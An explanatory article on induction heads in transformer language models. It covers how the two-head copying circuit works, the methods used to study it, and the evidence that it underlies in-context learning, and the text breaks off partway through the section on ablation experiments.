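# Induction heads as a simple mechanism behind sophisticated in-context behaviour

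## In-context learning and the question of what lies behind it

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its prompt to better predict later text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training (often billions of them), don't change. For example, someone can type three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get the right French word back. Some mechanism picks up the pattern while the model processes that one prompt.

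Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, say that in-context learning began to attract interest with GPT-2 and GPT-3, early large models that could translate, answer questions or do arithmetic depending only on the wording of the prompt. They also see it as a safety problem, because a model that adapts to its context is harder to predict after a long one. Researchers disagree about whether the examples in a prompt teach the model a new ability or only help it locate one it acquired in training. The same group had earlier described a possible mechanism, the induction head, which is a small component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Much of the debate since then has been about how much of in-context learning such a simple mechanism can explain.

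### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

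Loss measures how bad a prediction was. At position $t$ it is $L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. This objective has no explicit term for tasks or examples, which is part of why in-context learning was surprising.

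Nearly all large language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the standard design in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer, far more in large models today). The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by an MLP layer.

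The most useful way to picture the stack comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector at the top is therefore a sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $\ell$ counts the layers. One last matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into logits. (Normalisation steps rescale the vectors along the way, which complicates the bookkeeping without changing the picture.) Because the total is a sum, a researcher can isolate what a single component contributed, or take that contribution out.

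Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Take a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. To represent "it" well, the model needs information from "chicken" and "road", and a head can fetch it. The head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by one weight matrix to get a query $q_i$. From the vector at each position $j$, up to and including the current one, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ with two further matrices. The match between query and key decides how much of each value gets through:

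$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth matrix that brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. When people talk about where a head "attends", they mean the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. A layer has many heads running side by side, each with its own matrices.

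Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it then writes. A head's depth also matters, because a head in the second layer or later reads vectors that earlier heads have already added to, so its keys can reflect more than the token at that position. The copying circuit depends on this, since its induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

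An MLP layer (Jurafsky and Martin call it a feedforward layer) processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back down. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that, roughly, attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Some of the cleanest results on induction heads come from small attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, so it matters whether a given claim is about a model that has them.

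### Two measurements under one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different quantities, and a good part of the disagreement over induction heads comes from moving between them.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases a model gets right after a few worked examples in the prompt. To test English-to-French translation, for example, someone might write ten input-output pairs, add an eleventh input and check whether the model's answer is correct. The GPT-3 work popularized this sense of in-context learning, and it is what most people now mean by the term.

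Token-loss difference needs no task. It is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many ordinary documents:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

If the average loss were 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th (made-up numbers), the difference would be 0.4, meaning the model typically gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Subtracting in the other order makes the same improvement negative, so the sign convention matters when comparing published figures. Olsson and colleagues chose these two positions and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of the 512-token contexts they used, and by the 50th, basic properties of the text, such as its language and document type, are already clear.

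Few-shot accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly on a chosen task, while token-loss difference reflects everything about a long text that makes its later parts easier to predict. Much of that is repetition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "the Dursleys" in a Harry Potter book and "public static void" in Java code. A model could get much better at predicting strings like these without getting any better at translation. Token-loss difference also increases if a model gets worse at predicting the 50th token and stays the same at the 500th.

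Olsson and colleagues knew about both senses and chose the loss-based one because it is more general and does not depend on which tasks someone selects. They acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the two measures diverge and recommend giving them separate names.

### Answers in the prompt and answers from elsewhere

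*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates extractive few-shot tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt, from abstractive ones, whose answer the model has to generate. This distinction matters for any theory based on copying. Extractive tasks include picking the one fruit out of a list of animals and finding a person's name in a sentence. Giving a word's opposite is an abstractive task.

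Şahin and colleagues illustrate the two with short prompts. "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" should give "pen", which appears in the prompt. "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should give "Cairo", which doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from what training stored in its weights.

Copying could produce an extractive answer, but the simplest copying rule won't necessarily do so. In the "foil" prompt, the current token is the final colon, and the token after the previous colon was "foil". A model that simply repeated whatever followed the current token last time would wrongly answer "foil". To answer "pen", the model needs something more, such as a way of matching the first item of one list to the first item of another.

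The second caution is the reverse of the first: a model might score well on an abstractive task by repeating labels from the prompt. Todd and colleagues count sentiment classification as abstractive, but its only labels are "positive" and "negative", so a prompt with several examples very likely contains the correct label already. Şahin and colleagues raise this problem for tasks with few possible answers. A clean test of abstractive ability requires that the right answer be absent from the prompt, however the task is classified.

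### Ablation and activation patching

A head's attention weights show where it reads from, but not whether the model's answer depends on what it read. To test that, researchers interfere with the computation.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest version replaces a head's output with zeros. But zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later layers may receive a vector unlike any they normally receive. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the head's function. Mean ablation reduces this problem by substituting the head's average output over many prompts, which removes what was specific to the current prompt and keeps the rest.

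Activation patching inserts a component's output from one prompt into the model's run on another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's output with the saved one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Because both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, the procedure picks out the components that handle which landmark it is and leaves out those that handle the language or the general topic. Ablation lacks this control because it removes everything the component contributes at once.

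The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting an activation from the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, into a run on the corrupted (altered) prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how these tests can disagree, using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" into the position of "Peace", and a neuron in an MLP layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the head's output alone doesn't restore the completion, because "Peace" is still missing. An experimenter who ran only this test would conclude that the head was irrelevant, yet corrupting its output in the clean run breaks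 the completion. The same mistake is possible with the copying circuit, because it is also a chain in which a later component depends on an earlier one.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem: it can make an important head look dispensable. Some models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the backup usually makes up for only part of the loss, so disabling the original head still has a detectable, though smaller, effect.

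Good interventions give causal evidence that a component matters for a behaviour on the prompts tested. They don't establish that it matters on other prompts, and they don't by themselves show what it computes. For example, a head that only tracks where each example ends could be essential to a French translation task without encoding any information about French. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations. The resulting explanations are usually partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variance.

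### What the answer leaves open

When a model continues a pattern it has never seen, does the quality of the answer show how complex the computation behind it was?

Suppose the prompt is a long string of random tokens followed by the beginning of the same string, and the model completes the repeat without a mistake. The string almost certainly never appeared in the training data, so the model can't be recalling it from there. One lookup rule, applied repeatedly, would be enough to produce this impressive-looking result. Producing the single word "Cairo" might involve inferring from two examples that the task is to name capitals and then recalling the capital of Egypt. But "Cairo" appears near "Egypt" so often in ordinary writing that a model could also favour it while making little use of the examples. The output is the same either way, which is why Barez and colleagues hold that testing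 a model's answers on a finite set of inputs cannot establish for certain which mechanism produced them.

One view is that copying, exact or approximate, produces most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues propose this for models of every size, though they describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They use "induction head" for heads that match similar items as well as identical ones.

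Another possibility is that mechanisms separate from induction heads handle abstract tasks. Todd and colleagues describe attention heads whose summed outputs form a function vector, which can make a model perform a task with no examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt argue that few-shot performance depends primarily on heads of this kind.

The remaining view is that copying is an early stage of training from which the other mechanisms develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this explicitly as speculation, and Şahin and colleagues ask whether abstractive abilities need that stage. Ablating heads in a finished model can't settle the question, because a mechanism that was essential during training may no longer be used by the end. A direct test has to intervene during training.

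## How the two-head copying circuit works

A short lookup rule completes a repeated random string: if the current token is A, and B followed the previous A, predict B. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which shows how to build transformers by hand for particular tasks, defines the induction task in almost these words. Elhage and colleagues found heads that follow the rule in two-layer attention-only models, which are small enough for researchers to trace a behaviour to particular weight matrices. The rule requires two heads, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

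### The two steps

Take the prompt "cat sat mat cat" and treat each word as one token. Last time, "sat" followed "cat", so the rule predicts "sat".

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the current position's residual stream. Position 2 now carries its own token, "sat", and a record of the token before it, "cat". Position 3 carries "mat" and a record of "sat". The head does this whether or not any token repeats later.

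In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, "cat". It forms its keys from the records of preceding tokens, so the key at position 2 encodes "comes after cat". The query matches that key, so the head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the logit of "sat".

The circuit depends on this shift by one place. If the keys carried each position's own token, the query "cat" would match the first "cat", and the head would copy "cat". Olsson and colleagues point out that the identity of "sat" alone determines what the head writes, without affecting where it attends.

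The two records at position 2 also have to stay distinguishable, or the model would confuse "this is cat" with "this comes after cat". The residual stream in Elhage and colleagues' models typically had 768 dimensions, and each head worked with only 64, so a head can write its record into directions that the token's own vector barely uses.

### The same example in numbers

Suppose a match gets an attention score of 5 and everything else gets 0 (made-up values, already scaled for the softmax). At the second "cat", the induction head then has these options:

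| Position | Token | Preceding token, held in the key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | sat | cat | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | mat | sat | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | cat | mat | 0 | 0.7% |

The attention to "sat" comes from the softmax:

$$\alpha_{4,2} = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3e^0} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose that full attention to a token would raise its logit by 4 and leave all other logits unchanged. The head then adds about 3.92 to the logit of "sat", 0.05 to "cat" (which it reads from two positions) and 0.03 to "mat". Adding 3.92 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 50. If the rest of the model gave "sat" a probability of 1%, the head would raise it to about 34%. If "sat" comes next, the loss on that token is about 1.1 instead of 4.6.

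Once "sat" is in the prompt, the rule applies again. The earlier "sat" came before "mat", so the head attends to position 3 and promotes "mat". By repeating this step, a rule about single tokens can reproduce long passages. In an example from Olsson and colleagues, induction heads given the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" promote "sat on the mat".

The example is an easy case for the circuit because it is short and contains only one match. In a 512-token context with one match, a score of 5 would get only about 22% of the attention, because the other 511 positions would share the rest. The score would have to be about 10 to reach 98% again. A prompt can also contain several matches. In "cat sat cat ran cat", the keys for "sat" and "ran" match equally well and get about 49% of the attention each. Nothing in the minimal circuit favours the most recent match, so a model that attends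 more to it must also be using information about position.

Sometimes no earlier token matches. If every score were then 0, the softmax would spread attention evenly and the head would promote a random mixture of earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads instead attend to the first token, a special start marker. Value vectors at positions used this way are small, so the head writes very little into the residual stream.

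### Query-key and output-value circuits

A head's four weight matrices always act in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and the value and output matrices into $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. If the row vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the attention score is $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_k}$, and a head that attends only to position $j$ writes $x_j W_{OV}$. What Elhage and colleagues call the query-key circuit is the path from a pair of tokens to an attention score, and their output-value circuit is the path from the attended token to the logits. In a one-layer attention-only model, each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per table.

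The split causes visible errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever it attends to "keep". It will help complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it must also promote "keep … in bay", because its output depends on the attended token, not the current one. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind.

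One-layer models do copy. By the eigenvalue test described below, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were largely copying heads. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, judging by general statistics about which tokens follow which, and make them more likely. They cannot use how a token was followed earlier in this particular prompt. Compare two prompts:

- "cat sat dog mat cat", where the rule predicts "sat"
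- "dog sat cat mat cat", where the rule predicts "mat"

Attending from the last position, a first-layer head computes its score for "sat" from two tokens and their positions: "sat" at position 2 and "cat" at position 5. These are the same in both prompts, as are the tokens and positions that determine its score for "mat". The head must therefore give the same word the higher score in both prompts, although the right answer changes.

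A large enough one-layer model could get around this by other means. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that is big enough for the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* states that no single-layer transformer can do the task for sequences of length $N$ if its size grows more slowly than $N$. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough. These results apply to standard transformers, and a small change that mixes each key with the previous one removes the need for a second layer.

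### Key composition

In the second layer, the vector at position $j$ already contains what the previous-token head wrote there. Write $e_j$ for the starting vector of the token at position $j$, and $P$ for the previous-token head's output-value matrix. If that head attends entirely to the previous position, then $x_j = e_j + e_{j-1}P$, ignoring the other heads. Using only the current token's own vector as the query, the induction head's score (before scaling) splits into two terms:

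$$e_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \underbrace{e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}_{\text{current token against token } j} + \underbrace{e_i W_{QK} P^{\top} e_{j-1}^{\top}}_{\text{current token against the one before } j}$$

A first-layer head has only the first term. The second term makes induction possible if the combined matrix $W_{QK}P^{\top}$ gives a high score when the two tokens are the same and a low score otherwise.

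Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its key matrix. Heads can also compose through the query or value matrices, and *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) distinguishes the three by which matrix reads the earlier output. Query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what it moves. Two heads composed through the value matrix act like a single head with a combined attention pattern. When Elhage and colleagues removed the effects of value composition from their two-layer model, its loss barely changed.

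### Signs of matching and copying in the weights

If this account is right, the key-composition term should match each token with itself, and the output-value circuit should raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Both matrices would then map tokens back to themselves, and Elhage and colleagues tested the weights for this using eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an output-value circuit, an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a mixture of tokens that increases its own logits when the head attends to it. The mixture might be as narrow as different capitalisations of one word or as broad as all plural nouns. A matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas in a random matrix positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common and many are complex numbers.

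Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the two circuits, and the induction heads all fell in the extreme corner where both were positive. They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong key composition. But strong key composition could also have come with negative eigenvalues, and it doesn't measure the output-value circuit, so the result supports the proposed mechanism.

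Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of about 2.6 and 0.4, yet its top-left entry means that the first token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on themselves. All-positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average, and some tokens can be exceptions.

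### How closely trained heads follow the recipe

In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reproduced the circuit in other two-layer models and measured how well a simple description of each head fits. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss between ablating the head and leaving it intact. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and letting the head also match on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

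Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had affected their diagram of which heads compose in their model. The corrected diagram still shows strong key composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The division of labour between the two layers is better supported. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model that learned to recall labels paired with earlier items in its context with 99.99% accuracy. When the experimenters removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values intact, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. This suggests that by the end of training, the first layer affected the output almost entirely through the second.

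### A second route in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also reaches the same result using positions instead of records of preceding tokens. In "cat sat mat cat", an earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query turns this into position 2, so the head attends to "sat". This is called query composition because the earlier head's output enters through the induction head's query matrix.

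If a model represents positions with sine and cosine waves, a matrix can easily move a position forward by one. A position $p$ then appears as pairs of the form $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$, and rotating such a pair by the angle $\omega$ gives the pair for $p+1$. This method only works in models that put position information into the residual stream, where a head can copy it. GPT-2 does this, but the models Olsson and colleagues trained do not, nor do models with rotary position encoding, a popular alternative that applies position inside the attention calculation.

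### Identifying induction heads by their behaviour

The mechanism is much harder to read from the weights when a model has MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The sequence is random so that a head can't meet these criteria by attending to tokens that would be plausible in ordinary text.

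The prefix-matching score measures the first property. For a sequence of $n$ random tokens that appears twice in a row:

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\; i-n+1}$$

Position $i$ in the second copy holds the same token as position $i-n$ in the first, so position $i-n+1$ holds the token that came next. A head that always puts all its attention on position $i-n+1$ scores 1. For $n = 50$, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

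In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran a version of this test with 50 random tokens repeated four times. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads. About 3% of them scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

The prefix-matching score measures only attention, so a high score doesn't prove that a head is part of the circuit described above. It doesn't show what the head writes. For example, one head in Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. It also doesn't show how the attention arises, since GPT-2's position-based route would produce the same pattern. Crosbie and Shutova use the score as a proxy and say that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification. In small attention-only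 models, where researchers can check both, the score correlates well with the eigenvalue evidence.

Random tokens are also unusual input for a language model. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text and found that a head's full behaviour rarely matches what a narrow test suggests. For example, a head that earlier research had linked to measuring line width also connected the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. A head with a high prefix-matching score could likewise have other functions, and the score can miss heads that match on something looser than identical tokens.

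*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines the mechanism directly in the same model. The method breaks the residual stream into features, which are components with a recognisable meaning, and shows which pairs of features produce an attention score. Given a prompt that mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with a second "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". The researchers found a feature for "Mary" on the query side and one for "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, as expected from the two-head circuit.

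Kamath and colleagues also found other matches that contributed independently. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle appeared on both the query and key sides and raised the attention score, and the heads had a general bias towards names. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of the most relevant heads, in a simpler prompt about an Aunt Sally, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The minimal circuit is therefore recognisable in a large model, but even a simple repetition can also depend on matches of meaning.

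### What the rule can and cannot do

The copying circuit can repeat any sequence, including a new one. It needs no stored table of word pairs, because the matching step works the same way for every A and the copying step for every B. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. Such text is nothing like the training data, but the rule only requires that the earlier context is a good guide to what comes next.

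The circuit makes confident mistakes when the earlier text isn't a good guide to what comes next. If "sat" followed "cat" last time but "ran" follows it this time, the induction head raises the logit for "sat", and the model's prediction is worse than it would have been without the head.

The circuit alone also can't produce an answer that is absent from the context. Given the capitals prompt that ends in "Egypt:", the minimal circuit would promote "Athens" and "Beijing", which followed the earlier colons. Better matching wouldn't help, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt. To answer correctly, the model needs either another component that supplies "Cairo" or a head that writes something other than the token it reads.

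## The case that copying produces most in-context learning

Copying looks like a much better explanation for most in-context learning when the term means predicting the 500th token of a document more accurately than the 50th than when it means producing answers like "Cairo", which a rule that only repeats earlier tokens can't do. Much of the improvement in predicting later tokens comes from repetition in the document. Olsson and colleagues used this loss-based measure in 2022 when they proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

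They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and graded it by type of model. The table shows the best grade that any single argument earned:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

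The causal grades come from removing heads and measuring the damage. "Mechanistic" refers to reasoning from how induction heads are known to work.

The study followed 34 models, each through a single training run. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model, which let them see changes in fine detail. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The remaining models tested a different training dataset or a modified architecture. The researchers also ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times, all in small models.

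### An abrupt change early in training

Early in training, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training.

Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, while everywhere else its decline steadily flattened out. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. One-layer models formed no induction heads, their loss curves had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

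The result does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a text, but after the phase change it kept falling well beyond that point. The researchers also recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and plotted the two main directions in which these losses varied. On this plot, the path of every model with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change.

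The token counts are less general. The same paper puts the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens in its small models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on two training settings, the batch size $B$ (how many sequences the model processes per weight update) and the context size $C$ (how many tokens each sequence contains). Their fitted formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge is

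$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore delays induction heads until the model has seen about 55% more tokens. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

### What the models got better and worse at

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. Most of the differences involved repeated text. For example, the phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times and consists of four tokens, the last being "leys". After the phase change, the model was much better at predicting "leys" in a later occurrence.

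The model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the passage's first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had occurred twice before, each time followed by "Dursley", and the model now wrongly expected "Dursley" again. This error is more informative than the successes because copying would explain it, while a general improvement at English would not obviously explain it.

One paragraph is only an illustration, so the researchers also ran a broader test on the 10,000 recorded tokens. Let $d$ be the list of changes in loss on these tokens from the start to the end of the phase change, and let $a_h$ be the list of changes caused by ablating head $h$. They computed

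$$s_h = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} \cdot a_h$$

A negative $s_h$ means that removing the head shifts the model's losses back towards what they were before the phase change. Induction heads in the small models had a negative $s_h$, so removing one partly undid the phase change across many texts.

The way the circuit works also gives a reason to expect this pattern. As a text gets longer, the current token is more likely to have occurred before, so an induction head has more to copy from at the 500th token than at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues compare the head to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts from the most similar earlier case and improves as cases accumulate. This is a good argument that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of every size, but it doesn't show how much.

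If copying matters this much, the order of words in the earlier text should matter too. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) found that it does. But they also found that keeping only the nouns in the earlier text could slightly improve predictions, which is hard to reconcile with copying. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and point out that the improvement occurred only when the model had been retrained on the altered text.

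### What the timing leaves open

More than three quarters of the final token-loss difference formed during the phase change. Induction heads appeared at the same time, but the two could have a common cause. Perhaps this is when a model learns to make one layer use what an earlier layer wrote, which would allow induction heads to form and could allow many other circuits to form too. Induction heads would then appear exactly when in-context learning improved, even if they produced only a small part of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

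A scheduled change in the training settings could be another shared cause. The researchers found no such change that coincided with the phase change. In the small models, however, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

For the full-scale models, the timing is uncertain. Their snapshots came at every doubling of the number of training steps, which at the original batch size means at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these lies between 2.5 and 5 billion, so two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

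A much simpler model offers some evidence against the need for a common cause. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal two-layer attention-only model, with 19 parameters to track, trained to recall labels paired with items in its context. Three of the parameters grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. With the other parameters ablated, the induction head still emerged, slightly faster. An induction head can therefore form and lower the loss without help from any other mechanism, at least on a task where the answer can be looked up in the context. Many other skills help in predicting ordinary text, and the experiment can't show whether some of them develop at the same time as induction heads.

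### The smeared-key experiment

A stronger test is to change how easily a model can form induction heads and see whether in-context learning moves with them. A standard one-layer model can't form them because its keys carry no record of the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues gave the keys that information directly. In their "smeared-key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the previous position:

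$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a learned number, the only parameter the change adds to each head, and $\sigma$ converts it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token's key stays the same.

Consider the prompt "dog cat sat mat cat". Suppose the query for "cat" scores 5 against the key for "cat" and 0 against any other, and the head has learned a proportion of 0.2 (these numbers are made up). The key at "sat" is then 20% "sat" and 80% "cat", so it scores 4. Each "cat" position keeps only 20% of its own key and scores 1, while "dog" and "mat" score 0. After the softmax, "sat" gets about 88% of the attention, so a single head in a single layer has found the token that followed "cat" last time.

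If the hypothesis is right, one-layer versions of these models should now go through the phase change, and deeper versions, which could already form induction heads, might do so earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, the one-layer smeared-key model developed in-context learning, and the two-layer one developed it earlier than an ordinary model.

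This is better evidence than the timing alone. Each smeared-key model had an ordinary counterpart with the same training, so a scheduled change in the training settings can't explain the difference between them. The improvement also appeared with only one layer, where there is no second attention layer to combine with the first, so learning to combine layers can't explain it there.

The experiment shows that a large improvement is possible without combining layers, but not that deeper models get most of their improvement from induction, since deeper models can combine layers in ways that a one-layer model can't. The researchers tested smeared keys only in one-layer and two-layer models, and they rate the evidence for large models as weak. Smeared keys also make it easier for a head to respond to any pair of neighbouring tokens, so they could help with something besides induction.

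Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, provide some evidence on this last point. Their design mixes each head's keys and values with those at the previous position. On artificial sequences, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. But it was no better than an ordinary model at memorising about 200 fixed three-token sequences, so the benefit seems fairly specific to copying from context. They also trained models of 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters with the change and report better performance or faster training, so making induction easier seems to help at larger scales too. These larger-scale results concern language modelling in general, so they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction.

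### Changing the training data

Researchers can also make induction heads form earlier or later by changing a model's training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* with four models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to an induction head's formation, then repeated part of the training with the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, either left out or duplicated.

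Leaving these samples out of training delayed or weakened the induction heads, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect. In-context learning, measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, changed along with the heads. Unlike smeared keys, this intervention doesn't change the architecture.

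The influential samples complicate the interpretation because many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX markup or one short string repeated over and over. This kind of text teaches a model to exploit repetition, possibly in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues accept that hidden confounders remain possible. The interventions also mainly affected how quickly the heads developed, since the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without these samples.

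### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues regard their ablations as by far their strongest evidence for the models they ablated. For each test they ran the model twice, first recording where every head attended. In the second run, they set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to attend where they had in the first. This measures the effect of the information a head moves, but excludes its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant in this test, because its role in the copying circuit is to steer the induction head's attention.

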